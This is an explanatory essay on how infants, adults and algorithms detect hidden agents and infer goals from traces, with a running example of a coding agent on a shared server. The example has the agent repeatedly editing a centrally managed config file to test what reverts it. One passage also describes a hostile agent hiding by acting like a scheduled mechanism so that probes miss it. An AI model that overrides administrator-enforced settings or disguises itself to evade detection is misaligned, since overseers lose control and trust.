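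Movellan's *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency* uses a model to test whether making sounds and listening for replies is a sensible way to detect a responsive partner. The model's learner can only make a sound or stay silent, and it hears only whether there is a sound. Right after making a sound, it hears itself, which gives it no information about a partner. A partner would answer about 0.8 to 2.4 seconds later, and any sound after that is background noise. The rate of sounds in the answering period differs from the background rate when a responsive partner is present and matches it otherwise.

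The learner therefore has to make sounds to observe whether they are answered, and wait between them to observe the background. The best strategy in the model was to make a sound, then wait to make another until the uncertainty about the answering rate was about nine times the uncertainty about the background rate. Movellan simulated a quiet room in which every sound got an answer, and started the learner with a 1% probability that a partner was present. By the fourth answer, some 30 seconds in, the probability had passed 50%. The learner made a sound every 5.9 seconds on average, close to the boy's average of 5.8, but the comparison involves only one infant.

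The coding agent could do the same with the configuration file by changing the number at irregular times, leaving it alone in between, and recording how long each reversion takes. If Puppet checks the file every 30 minutes, the delay will be anything up to 30 minutes, depending only on when in the cycle the edit falls. If the 4 always returns two minutes after an edit, something is responding to the edits.

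Something that responds to an action needn't be an agent. Watson's mobile was a mechanism, and a short script that monitors a file can undo a change faster than any person could. A response shows that a connection exists, but not that there is a goal behind it. Infants seem to use more than the response itself. In Beier and Carey (2013), infants observed an entity interacting with someone else and treated it as an intentional agent only in some conditions, apparently depending on whether they could see the exchange as social.

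### When both sides are searching

Movellan's learner looks for a partner who only responds, but in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart studied two people looking for each other. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. Ten pairs of blindfolded people sat in separate rooms and moved a computer mouse along an invisible 600-pixel line whose ends were joined. They felt a tap on a finger of the other hand whenever they passed over their partner, a fixed object or a moving lure. The lure followed the partner at a distance of 50 pixels and copied every movement exactly. The tap was the same for all three, and participants were asked to click when they thought they had met their partner.

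Individually, participants could tell moving things from fixed ones but not a person from that person's lure. Of their clicks, 66% followed contact with the partner, 23% contact with the lure and 11% contact with the fixed object. But they also touched their partner far more often than the lure (52% of all contacts against 15%). Per contact, they clicked slightly more often on the lure than on the partner, and much less often on the fixed object.

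The pairs succeeded because people who felt a tap tended to turn back to feel it again. When two partners met, both felt the tap and both turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone touched the lure, its owner felt nothing and moved on, taking the lure along.

Lenay and Stewart then gave each kind of object its own sound and asked 20 people which sound belonged to their partner. The share who answered correctly rose from 65% in the first session to 85% in the fourth and last, so people could learn to use the pattern of the interaction when they could tell the objects apart. In *A Minimal Turing Test*, participants who only heard a sound at each crossing did no better than chance at telling whether they were interacting with another person. They answered correctly when they could also see the other moving as they themselves moved.

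A reversion is like one of those taps, because it shows only that two parties have touched the same file. If two coding agents both keep returning to check their settings, each will find many signs of the other in that file but won't be able to recognize an agent from any single one. Comparing its own edits with a record of when the other account logs in and what it opens would bring a coding agent closer to observing how the other acts.

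### Thermostats, sync jobs and trained systems

Different criteria classify a thermostat differently. Dennett called it the simplest artifact for which the intentional stance makes sense. According to Orseau and colleagues, this is because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still turn on the cooler in a cold room, so by their criterion it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. If someone tested the thermostat by opening a window, it would respond promptly.

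A mechanism can relay an agent's responses. A scheduled sync job that copies a folder from another machine every hour seems to be a mechanism because a short rule describes it, it doesn't adapt when its copies stop having any effect, and its timing doesn't depend on anyone's edits. But a colleague may be watching the server and editing the original folder in response to what they see, and the job would deliver those edits up to an hour late. A coding agent that checks its new file after twenty minutes would conclude that nothing had responded, when the response hadn't arrived yet.

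The criteria also give different results for trained systems. Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's network a strong candidate for description in terms of goals. Kenton and colleagues argue that a policy that no longer changes after training generally isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions began to have different effects. They count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects. The same reasoning applies to evolved behavior. A moth that circles a lamp doesn't adjust to the lamp, but natural selection might have changed the behavior if lamps had been around for long enough.

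A coding agent built on a language model is harder to classify as an agent or a mechanism. Its network stays fixed while it works, but if it reads that the workers now depend on another file, it will edit that file instead. One can call this a new policy or the same policy with a new input. The difference hardly matters to an observer on the server, because the agent does the same thing under either description.

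The hardest case is an agent that hides by acting like a mechanism. It could restore the main file exactly every 30 minutes and never touch the new one. *Agents and Devices* would classify it as a device, and the probe would miss it. If half of all hostile agents hid this way, the probability that a hostile agent removes the new file would fall from 60% to 30%. Finding the file untouched would then lower the probability of hostility only to 16%, not 10%. But hiding also works against the agent's goals, since it has to let the service run with 8 workers while it hides. A probe is therefore most useful if a hostile agent would have to give up something it wants in order to ignore it.

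### Does agency depend on the observer?

The disagreement about thermostats reflects a more general objection from Abel and colleagues, who argue that something is an agent only relative to a frame of reference that the observer chooses. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal, and they argue that each of these depends on a prior choice. For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The coding agent's forgotten script raises the same choice. The script is part of the agent if the boundary includes everything the agent has started, but part of the environment if the boundary includes only what the agent is doing now.

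*Discovering Agents* gives an example in which the choice of variables changes what the algorithm labels a decision or a goal. A blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If a modeler includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out only the blueprint, and the goal if the modeler leaves out only the readings.

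Kenton and colleagues accept this and see no contradiction, since someone did choose a blueprint and someone did choose to produce that kind of thermometer. They advise modelers to choose variables they care about and know how to measure and change. Abel and colleagues, who argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work, suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett.

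The best frame for the coding agent depends on how far ahead it is planning. Over the next half hour, it can treat Puppet as a mechanism that will restore the file on schedule. Over the next month, it does better to treat Puppet and its administrator together as an agent, because the administrator may change the rule if someone gives a good reason. Whether the new file disappears doesn't depend on the frame, and neither does whether it disappears only when it changes the number of workers.

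### Agents in unlabeled data

All these tests start with a candidate agent, such as the triangle, the mouse or whatever restores the file. Recent methods for unsupervised agent discovery are meant to work without one. They take raw recordings of many variables over time, with no labels to show which belong together, and look for groups that have a boundary. One way to define the boundary, which Abel and colleagues also mention, is as a Markov blanket. This is a set of inputs and outputs such that, once an observer knows them, the variables inside give no further information about those outside. A program can group variables that carry a lot of information about one another and then test whether each group has such a boundary. The test has to allow some leakage, because no real boundary separates the inside from the outside perfectly.

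This method tends to miscount agents. Two agents that share a disk affect each other through it, so the method may merge them. Ten copies of a backup program that all do the same thing at midnight also look like one agent. The method can easily assign variables that rarely change to the wrong group, and an unrecorded common cause can shift an agent's boundary. It has worked on simple simulated agents but has not yet found agents in real-world data. An administrator who records every process on the server might eventually use it to count the agents there. The coding agent couldn't, because it can see only the file, and the variables it would need are inside the co-actor.

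## Do people infer hidden agents too readily?

Infants can infer the presence of a person they haven't seen. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, showed forty 12-month-olds a small stage with a low wall across it. A hidden experimenter threw a red beanbag over the wall from one side, and it landed in the middle. After up to ten repetitions, a human arm reached onto the stage once the beanbag had landed, either from the side the beanbag had come from or from the opposite side.

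Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 20 infants who saw the arm looked at it for an average of 6.1 seconds when it came from the side where the beanbag had started and 8.1 seconds when it came from the other side. The other 20 saw a toy train roll in instead of the arm, and looked about equally long for both sides (7.6 and 7.7 seconds). The infants apparently expected a person, but not a train, to be where the beanbag had started.

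Infants expected the arm to come from the same side as the object only if the object couldn't move by itself. Saxe and colleagues showed another 16 infants a furry puppet jumping across the stage, then used it in place of the beanbag. These infants did not look longer at the arm when it came from the opposite side. Forty 10-month-olds who saw the beanbag responded much as the older infants had, looking for 8.4 seconds when the arm came from the same side and 10.5 seconds when it came from the opposite one. Half of them had never touched the beanbag, which made no difference, so they were probably not just associating it with hands. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, dates such inferences to between 7 and 10 months.

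An inferred agent may also help toddlers understand what happens next. In *Mind the Gap*, a block slid toward a base and a toy airplane started up. Some toddlers saw the block come out from behind a barrier, already moving. They later looked longest when the airplane started without the block touching the base, or failed to start after the block touched it. Toddlers who had seen the block start moving by itself showed no such difference. One explanation is that toddlers see the block as a cause only if they think someone pushed it.

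The infants in the beanbag experiment correctly inferred a hidden person, since someone had thrown the beanbag. But none of them saw a machine launch a beanbag, so the experiment can't show whether they would have inferred a person in that case too.

### Order without an agent

Order can also be a sign of an agent. Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) showed infants a ball rolling toward blocks behind a screen. When the screen dropped, the blocks had gone from messy to neat or from neat to messy. According to *Making messes brings babies closer to people* (2014), 12-month-olds looked longer when a plain ball seemed to have tidied the blocks, but looked equally long at both outcomes when the ball had eyes and moved by itself. Seven-month-olds showed no clear pattern. A second experiment, which compared a mechanical claw with a hand, again suggested that infants expect an inanimate object to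 make a mess rather than tidy one up. Ma and Xu (2013) also reported that infants' expectations link order to agents.

Infants might associate order with people because they often see adults tidying, or they might reason about causes and find no explanation for neat blocks other than a person. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested these two possibilities on 60 adults with an animated staircase on which each stair played a note. A curtain hid the staircase while five notes sounded. Participants then rated whether a ball had rolled down the stairs or a cartoon character called Fred had been there, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

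On one staircase the notes ran in order from high to low, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other they were mixed up, so a ball would play a jumble. These were the average ratings:

| Notes heard | Staircase in order | Staircase mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | +1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

Participants chose the ball whenever a ball could have produced the notes. Psychologists call this explaining away, where a known cause that accounts for an event weakens the case for another cause. When the staircase was in order, participants even took jumbled notes as evidence for Fred. These choices don't fit a simple association between order and agents, which should have made both scales suggest Fred on either staircase.

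Schachner and Kim excluded 34 other participants, 24 of them for failing questions about which stairs played the highest and lowest notes, so the ratings come from people who understood how the staircase worked. Likewise, a coding agent can attribute a reverted edit to a program such as Puppet, rather than to a hidden agent, only if it knows that such a program may manage the file.

### Robbers and millionaires

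Adults can also take a hidden agent into account when they learn from what happens to them. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, in which hidden agents sometimes determined the outcome of a choice. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* (Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues, 2020) adapts the task for 90 people aged 7 to 25. Participants repeatedly chose between two mines and found either gold or rocks. In one territory, a robber sometimes replaced the gold in both mines with rocks. In another, a millionaire sometimes put gold in both, and in a third, a sheriff distributed gold and rocks at random. Participants knew which agent was present but never saw it intervene. After each outcome, they said whether they thought the agent had caused it.

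Suppose, using invented figures, that the robber intervenes 30% of the time and the better mine otherwise yields gold 70% of the time. The miner then finds rocks with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51, and the robber causes 0.30/0.51, or about 59%, of them. Rocks are therefore weak evidence about the mine, while gold can only have come from the mine. A rational miner in the robber's territory should learn more from gold than from rocks, and one in the millionaire's territory should do the opposite.

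The adults in Dorfman and colleagues' experiments learned in this way. So did the adults in Cohen and colleagues' study, and the adolescents showed a similar but more flexible pattern. Children aged 7 to 12 also blamed the robber mostly for rocks and credited the millionaire mostly with gold. When they chose a mine, though, they seemed to disregard possible interference and count every outcome as information about the mine. A model without hidden agents had a 98% probability of being the best of seven models for the children's choices.

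Unlike the coding agent on the server, all the participants knew that there was another agent and roughly what it did.

### The hyperactive agency detection device

Some scholars of religion nevertheless think that people infer agents too readily. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people tend to perceive humans where there are none, and he linked this to belief in supernatural beings. The psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to perceiving animals and signs of agency in general. He proposed that the mind contains a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), which detects agents even when the evidence is ambiguous. In his account, people then use other mental abilities to attribute desires and intentions to the supposed agent.

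The evolutionary argument for HADD is that missing a real agent can do much more harm than a false alarm. Someone who mistakes the wind for a leopard and runs away loses a little time and energy, but ignoring a real leopard could be fatal. When the harms differ this much, it makes sense to act on even a small probability that an agent is present, as the threshold formula under "When does an unexplained change point to another agent?" implies. Error management theory applies this reasoning to evolution in general, arguing that natural selection can favor a bias toward the less harmful error even if it makes an animal wrong more often.

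This explains why an animal should run, but not why it should believe a leopard is there. Some evolutionary biologists object that an animal would escape faster by reacting to a shape, such as a pair of eyes, without first working out what caused it. A defender of HADD could answer that running isn't always enough. Someone who suspects a rival is hiding nearby has to think about what the rival might do next, which requires representing the rival as an agent.

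In explanations of religion, HADD is supposed to give people the impression that an unseen being is present. They may interpret this being as a ghost, spirit or god, and the experience may help them form or keep a belief in such beings. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner thought that detecting too many agents could be a foundation for belief in God but couldn't fully account for it, since people must also be able to imagine God's mind.

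The hypothesis predicts that ambiguous evidence will lead to more false alarms than misses, and that threatening situations will increase the false alarms. It also predicts that people who are especially prone to false alarms will tend to hold more supernatural beliefs.

### Frightened people in a foggy forest

*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) and *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2025) both tested the prediction about threat. In the 2025 study, 199 people explored a foggy forest in virtual reality and pressed a button whenever they perceived a being. The forest contained no beings, so every detection was a false alarm.

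A forest like this can show whether frightened people report more beings, but not whether they are worse at telling beings from trees. To measure that, the researchers would have to make some of the shapes in the fog real beings and count misses as well as false alarms.

Experiments have not firmly established that fear makes people detect agents that aren't there. In *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self*, Vehar, Potheegadoo and Blanke (2022) say the "narrative style" of Guthrie's and Barrett's theories makes them hard to test, and cite "numerous studies with conflicting results", including work by Maij. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) still call the effects of threat on agency detection "proposed".

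### Expectation instead of a fixed bias

The cognitive scientist Marc Andersen offered a different explanation in 2019, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and revises its predictions when they are wrong. The brain weighs each prediction's prior probability against the sensory evidence, roughly following Bayes' rule. If so, people should perceive agents that aren't there mainly when they expect agents and can't see or hear clearly.

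For example, suppose a rustle is twice as likely if someone is nearby as if nobody is. A walker who thought there was a 1% chance of company should raise that to about 2%. A pilgrim who thought there was a 50% chance of a spirit should raise that to about 67%. Both reasoned correctly from their priors, but only the pilgrim now thinks someone is probably there. A clear view of the empty path would outweigh either prior. According to Szymanek and colleagues, religious practices often combine high expectations with dim light, mist or noise.

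Andersen and colleagues tested the idea in virtual reality and found that expecting agents and having unreliable sensory information contributed to false detections. Szymanek and colleagues then tested it with walking movements, one of the simplest signs of a person. They showed 74 people two-second animations of white dots on a black background. In half the animations, 12 dots marked the body of a walking person, and in the other half the same dots were scattered across the screen. Between 24 and 192 extra moving dots made the walker harder to see. The researchers told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and told the other group that 25% did.

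Because there were real walkers, the researchers could count both kinds of error. They calculated each person's response bias, c, from the share of walkers that the person reported (the hit rate) and the share of walkerless animations in which the person reported one (the false alarm rate):

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations above or below 50%. Someone who reports 80% of the walkers and has a 20% false-alarm rate gets a c of 0. A more cautious person, with 60% hits and 10% false alarms, gets about 0.5. A HADD should push c below zero as the evidence becomes more ambiguous.

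The group that expected more walkers was readier to report one. The groups' average c differed by 0.53 (1.55 standard deviations) with the most noise and by 0.79 standard deviations with the least. This gap grew most clearly at the last step, from 96 to 192 extra dots.

A perfectly rational observer who believed the researchers would show the same pattern. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an observer who thinks a walker appears with probability p makes the fewest errors by setting

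c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where d′ measures how well the observer can tell walkers from scattered dots. The best values of c are −1.1/d′ for people who expect 75% and +1.1/d′ for people who expect 25%. These are 1.1 apart if d′ is 2, and 2.2 apart if more noise lowers d′ to 1. The participants' difference of 0.53 was smaller than either, so if their d′ was in this range, they relied on the stated percentages less than they should have. Their expectations were wrong only because the researchers had misinformed them.

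### Does the experiment refute HADD?

In both groups, more noise made people more likely to say there was no walker. They tended to miss walkers rather than see ones that weren't there, which Szymanek and colleagues regard as strong evidence against HADD. The researchers also found no direct link between response bias and supernatural beliefs. In an earlier study, van Elk found that believers in the paranormal mistakenly saw walkers more often than skeptics did. But he and his colleagues later found that exposing people to supernatural ideas didn't change their response bias in a similar task.

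A defender of HADD could reasonably reply that missing a dot figure on a screen is harmless, whereas the evolutionary argument concerns animals and people who might attack. If the system produces false alarms only in danger, a laboratory experiment would not trigger it.

The results also don't entirely fit the expectation account. One group expected 75% walkers and the other 25%, so the average expectation was 50%, and it isn't obvious why participants as a whole said "no" more often as noise increased. Perhaps they reported a walker only if they recognized one, and otherwise took not seeing one as evidence that there was none.

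Szymanek and colleagues also acknowledge that people who could hardly see anything may have answered according to the percentage they had heard. In that case, expectation would have changed their guesses rather than what they saw. The effect appeared only among participants who hadn't guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but the comparison was exploratory, and only 26 people had guessed the purpose.

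The two theories also become hard to tell apart if evolution has given people a high prior probability of agents, because such a prior would produce false alarms in poor light, just as HADD is supposed to do. The theories should differ in how easily information changes the bias. In the dot experiment, a single sentence from a researcher could shift people's answers in either direction, so whatever tendency people start with isn't rigid.

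### The feeling of a presence

Some people feel that someone is near them without seeing or hearing anyone. Mountaineers, solo sailors, shipwreck survivors and people with epilepsy, schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease have reported this. The feeling can be so vivid that they turn around to look for the presence or offer it a chair. It doesn't seem to need an ambiguous shape or a rustle to trigger it.

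Vehar and colleagues argue that the visitor is the person's own body. The brain normally predicts what a movement will feel like, and the match between prediction and sensation helps a person recognize the movement as their own. If the two conflict, the person may attribute the sensation to somebody else. The coding agent on the server would make a similar mistake if it blamed an intruder for the effects of its own forgotten script.

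Blanke and colleagues built a pair of robots to create such a conflict. The participant, wearing a blindfold and headphones playing white noise, moves the robot in front by poking a finger forward. A second robot behind the participant makes the same movement and touches the participant's back. This already feels odd, because the hand moves forward while the touch comes from behind. The researchers can also delay the touch by up to half a second.

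Healthy participants and people with Parkinson's disease have reported feeling a presence in this setup. In the patients, the feeling was significantly associated with delayed touches, and whether it occurred depended on the length of the delay. In earlier work, Arzy and colleagues induced the feeling of a presence by electrically stimulating the brain near the border of the temporal and parietal lobes. As they repeated the stimulation, the presence began to seem as if it had intentions and was trying to interfere.

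The robot experiments show that conflicting signals from the body can produce the feeling of another person, even without a suspicious sight or sound, but not that this happened to mountaineers. The explanation also poorly fits beanbags, tidy blocks and altered files, which are traces outside the observer's body. Vehar and colleagues accept that both kinds of mechanism probably contribute, but consider bodily signals more basic to the perception of supernatural agents. Blanke has a commercial interest in the method, as an inventor on a patent for inducing presences with robots and a cofounder of a company that develops applications of it.

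### How accurate are people?

In the gold-mine task, experimenters can count errors about hidden agents because they know when the agent intervened. In a later study with this task, participants believed on average that the agent had intervened in 46.8% of trials, when it had actually intervened in 30%.

Requiring a yes-or-no answer can produce some excess. In the earlier example, the robber is the more probable cause whenever the better mine yields rocks, so a perfectly rational miner would blame him every time. That would be in 51% of trials, although he intervenes in only 30%. But by the same figures, a rational miner at the better mine would never credit the millionaire, who is responsible for only 38% of the gold. The format alone therefore probably doesn't explain the high average, and people do seem to blame or credit hidden agents too often in this task.

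People are also more likely to infer an agent behind bad outcomes. Cohen and colleagues' participants attributed more outcomes to hidden agents when they found rocks rather than gold, although younger participants were more inclined than older ones to credit an agent with gold. Adults may blame others for their losses and take credit for their successes. The tendency may begin in infancy. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports that six-month-olds appeared to treat a mechanical claw as an agent if it had blocked someone's attempt to reach a goal, but not if it had helped. This could reflect a bias toward suspecting agents when something goes wrong, or a response to the unhelpful claw slamming a box shut, since infants looked longer at the slamming.

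People's accuracy therefore seems to depend on what they have to judge. They are fairly good at recognizing when an event needs an agent to explain it, at least if they understand the other possible explanations. When they have poor information about whether someone is there, they can miss a real person as well as imagine one. They err most clearly by holding a known agent responsible too often, and they probably do this more when they have lost something. Believing that the agent also means them harm is a further step, discussed in "When does reasoning about hidden intentions become paranoia?"

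## How can goals be inferred from traces?

An observer who has concluded that another agent is at work can infer its goal by asking which goals would make its behavior sensible. This is called inverse planning because it reasons from actions back to a goal, the reverse of planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of how people understand one another. People in their experiments could see the actor move, but later researchers applied the same reasoning to actors who had left only traces.

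### Planning in reverse

The observer first needs an assumption about how agents choose their actions. If it assumed that they always take the shortest route, a single misstep would rule out the true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the best action and choose other actions less often the worse they are. Let Q(a, g) be the value of action a to an agent with goal g. In the example below, this is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. The agent chooses a with probability

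P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all the actions it could take)

The number β measures how reliable the agent is. An agent with a β of zero acts at random, and one with a high β almost always does what is best for its goal. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each goal:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) × P(g) / (the same product summed over all goals)

An agent stands in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. It is equally likely to be heading for A, in the top left corner, or B, in the top right corner, and it can step up, left or right. If it steps up, it can still reach either goal in three steps total, so the observer learns nothing about its goal. If it steps left, it needs three steps total to reach A but five to reach B. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, an agent heading for A steps left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻³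 + e⁻⁵), or 47%. For an agent heading for B, the probability is 6%. After a step left, the probability that the agent is heading for A is 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.06), or about 88%. It would be 98% if β were 2 and 73% if β were 0.5, because a less reliable agent's steps are weaker evidence of its goal.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, which they described as an alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused along the way, and people rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

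When the model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 when it assumed one fixed goal. A simple rule that used only the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because in most of the animations the last move and the whole path pointed to the same goal. The rule failed when the last move fitted two goals but an earlier detour fitted only one of them. People's ratings reflected the detour, as did the model's inferences. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight which goal the alien had had earlier. The correlation with their judgments was 0.95 for the version with changing goals and 0.57 for the version with a fixed goal.

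### Cookie crumbs

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), participants saw a room from above but never saw the person who had walked through it. The room had doors, sometimes walls, a goal in each of three corners, and a small pile of cookie crumbs the person had dropped. Participants had to say which door the person had used and which goal the person was heading for.

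Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose that people solve this by event reconstruction, which means working out what the person probably did and reading the goal from that. Their model adds up all the paths the person could have taken:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = the sum over all paths of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The last factor is again the noisily rational planner. The other factor describes how actions leave traces. In this model, the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs on any square of the path, so each square of a four-square path has a 1/4 chance of getting them.

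The small grid can illustrate this with its only door in the middle of the bottom row and a third goal, C, in the left square of the middle row. For simplicity, this example assumes that people take each shortest path equally often and are equally likely to leave crumbs in any square along it. Crumbs in the bottom left corner rule out B, because no shortest path to B crosses that corner. One of the three shortest paths to A crosses it, and each path covers four squares, so the probability of crumbs there is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. One of the two shortest paths to C crosses it, and each covers three squares, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the three goals were equally probable beforehand, the person was going to C with a probability of 67% and to A with a probability of 33%. Crumbs in the center square would have a probability of 1/6 for every goal, so they would not help distinguish between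 the goals.

Across 23 rooms, the model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average judgments of 40 people. A statistical rule based on the distances between crumbs, goals and doors reached only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to people's answers. Another 160 people saw the crumbs as well as which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits, and the model predicted how they combined the two, with a correlation of 0.91.

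The researchers then asked 40 other people to draw the path. The doors and goals of the drawn paths correlated with the first group's judgments at 0.89. This is good evidence that people can reconstruct events, though it doesn't prove that the first group did so before answering. In a last experiment, people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. The correlation fell to 0.76, with a wide margin of error (0.43 to 0.91), so people may be worse at counting unseen actors than at inferring where one was going.

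Traces can also reveal what somebody knew. Lopez-Brau and colleagues imagine a house where drawers and cabinets are open throughout but only one valuable object is missing. The thieves apparently knew that it was in the house but not where. In *The Signature of All Things*, 35 children, most aged four to six, could match a person's state of mind with the trace the person had left. According to a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), young children can tell from a picture of open and closed drawers how certain someone was about where to look. Similarly, a server record showing that someone opened forty files before changing one would suggest a search.

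In the crumb experiments, the researchers told participants that somebody had been in the room, had walked straight to one of three goals, and had left the crumbs. A coding agent that finds an altered file doesn't get this help. It has to work out whether another actor was there, what goals that actor might have had, how directly it pursued them, and whether it made the change.

### The intact vase

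A trace can also be something an actor left unchanged. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot starts work there. In their main example, a robot has to cross a room to a purple door. Its user, Alice, forgot to tell it to avoid the vase in the way, but the robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room.

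Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that half the short routes across the room go through the vase and that Alice has crossed five times. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have had a 1/32 chance of surviving, or about 3%. If she cared, it would almost certainly have survived. The intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 32. The carpet beside it provides very little evidence, since it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

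The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for many possible preferences at once. It describes Alice's reward as a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and searches for the weights that make the present state most probable:

1. It starts with some weights and calculates how a noisily rational Alice would act if she had them.
2. It considers every history of a given length that could have led to the present state, and weights each by its probability.
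3. It compares the features in those histories with the features that the simulated Alice would produce if she were free to act.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the process until the two agree.

If the weights imply that Alice enjoys breaking vases, for example, the simulated Alice breaks the vase. But the vase is intact in every history that fits the evidence, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

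Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds, and the robot behaved as they wanted in four. It avoided the vase in one world and a moving toy train in another. In a third, it picked apples without instructions because it saw two apples in a basket near some trees. In the fourth, it supplied the train with a battery, even when its instructions mentioned only the purple door. Two methods that penalized side effects failed on the apples and on this version of the battery task because they also discouraged useful changes.

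In the fifth world, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot broke it. RLSP's inference was correct given the information it had, because the vase would have been intact whether or not Alice cared about it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have hit the vase, and left the vase alone.

The robot's inference also depends on how long it thinks Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has had only a little time to pick them, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had a hundred steps. An intact vase, by contrast, is stronger evidence that she protected it the longer she has been there.

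RLSP needs a complete model of how the world works and a list of features that someone has written by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced much of this with neural networks that learn the features and simulate backwards from the present. From a single snapshot of a simulated "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. (The snapshot included the speed of each joint, so it contained more than a photograph would.)

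Simulating the past didn't always help. For running backward, the program scored 5,730 from one snapshot, while a simpler method that tried only to stay close to the snapshot's features scored 12,443. But the simpler method failed almost completely at balancing a pendulum and couldn't reproduce the cheetah's balancing. The program's model also assumes that a single agent produced the present state, a limitation that matters on a shared server. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic environment many people act at once and constrain one another.

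### Goals that fit equally well

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behavior, has always had the problem that many rewards explain the same behavior. An agent that is indifferent to everything might do anything, so indifference is consistent with every trace. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 to choose the reward under which the actor's behavior beats every alternative by a margin. This yields a single answer, but the actor may have had another goal. The paper also cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward carries over to new environments if the observer has seen behavior in sufficiently different ones, even if the observer can't identify the reward completely. An observer therefore learns more from seeing how the actor behaves in new circumstances than from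 seeing it revert a change again.

When an algorithm infers goals from traces, it can mistake a side effect for an aim. In the vase room, RLSP gave carpets a small positive value because most of Alice's likely routes crossed them. In the battery world, Alice had put a battery into the train, and the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she wanted fewer batteries. It had no good way to tell these apart, since she couldn't do one without the other. Similarly, a co-actor that deletes logs to free disk space could look as if it wanted to hide its tracks. An aim can also leave no trace. Lindner and colleagues note that if Bob is too busy to tidy his room, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

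The observer also has to assume that the actor plans much as it would, with similar beliefs and abilities. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that a robot can walk through the wall of a grid and come out on the other side. This person thinks every corner is close to the goal, so an observer unaware of the belief could conclude that the person likes corners. The paper argues that a suitable method can recover the person's true preferences from choices between parts of paths, despite the false belief. The coding agent could ask its user to make such choices, but it couldn't ask a co-actor it can't find.

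Sometimes an action looks odd because the observer has misunderstood the situation. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for machine observers, includes scenes in which an agent jumps while a screen hides what is beneath it. A good observer should infer that there is an obstacle behind the screen, not that the agent likes jumping. Likewise, an odd change that a coding agent finds on a server may be a sensible response to a limit the coding agent hasn't discovered.

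The actor is also not always competent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods can still infer the learner's preferences, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it. A coding agent that reads every file before changing it may take an overwritten file as a sign of malice when the co-actor just didn't read it first.

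### Planted evidence

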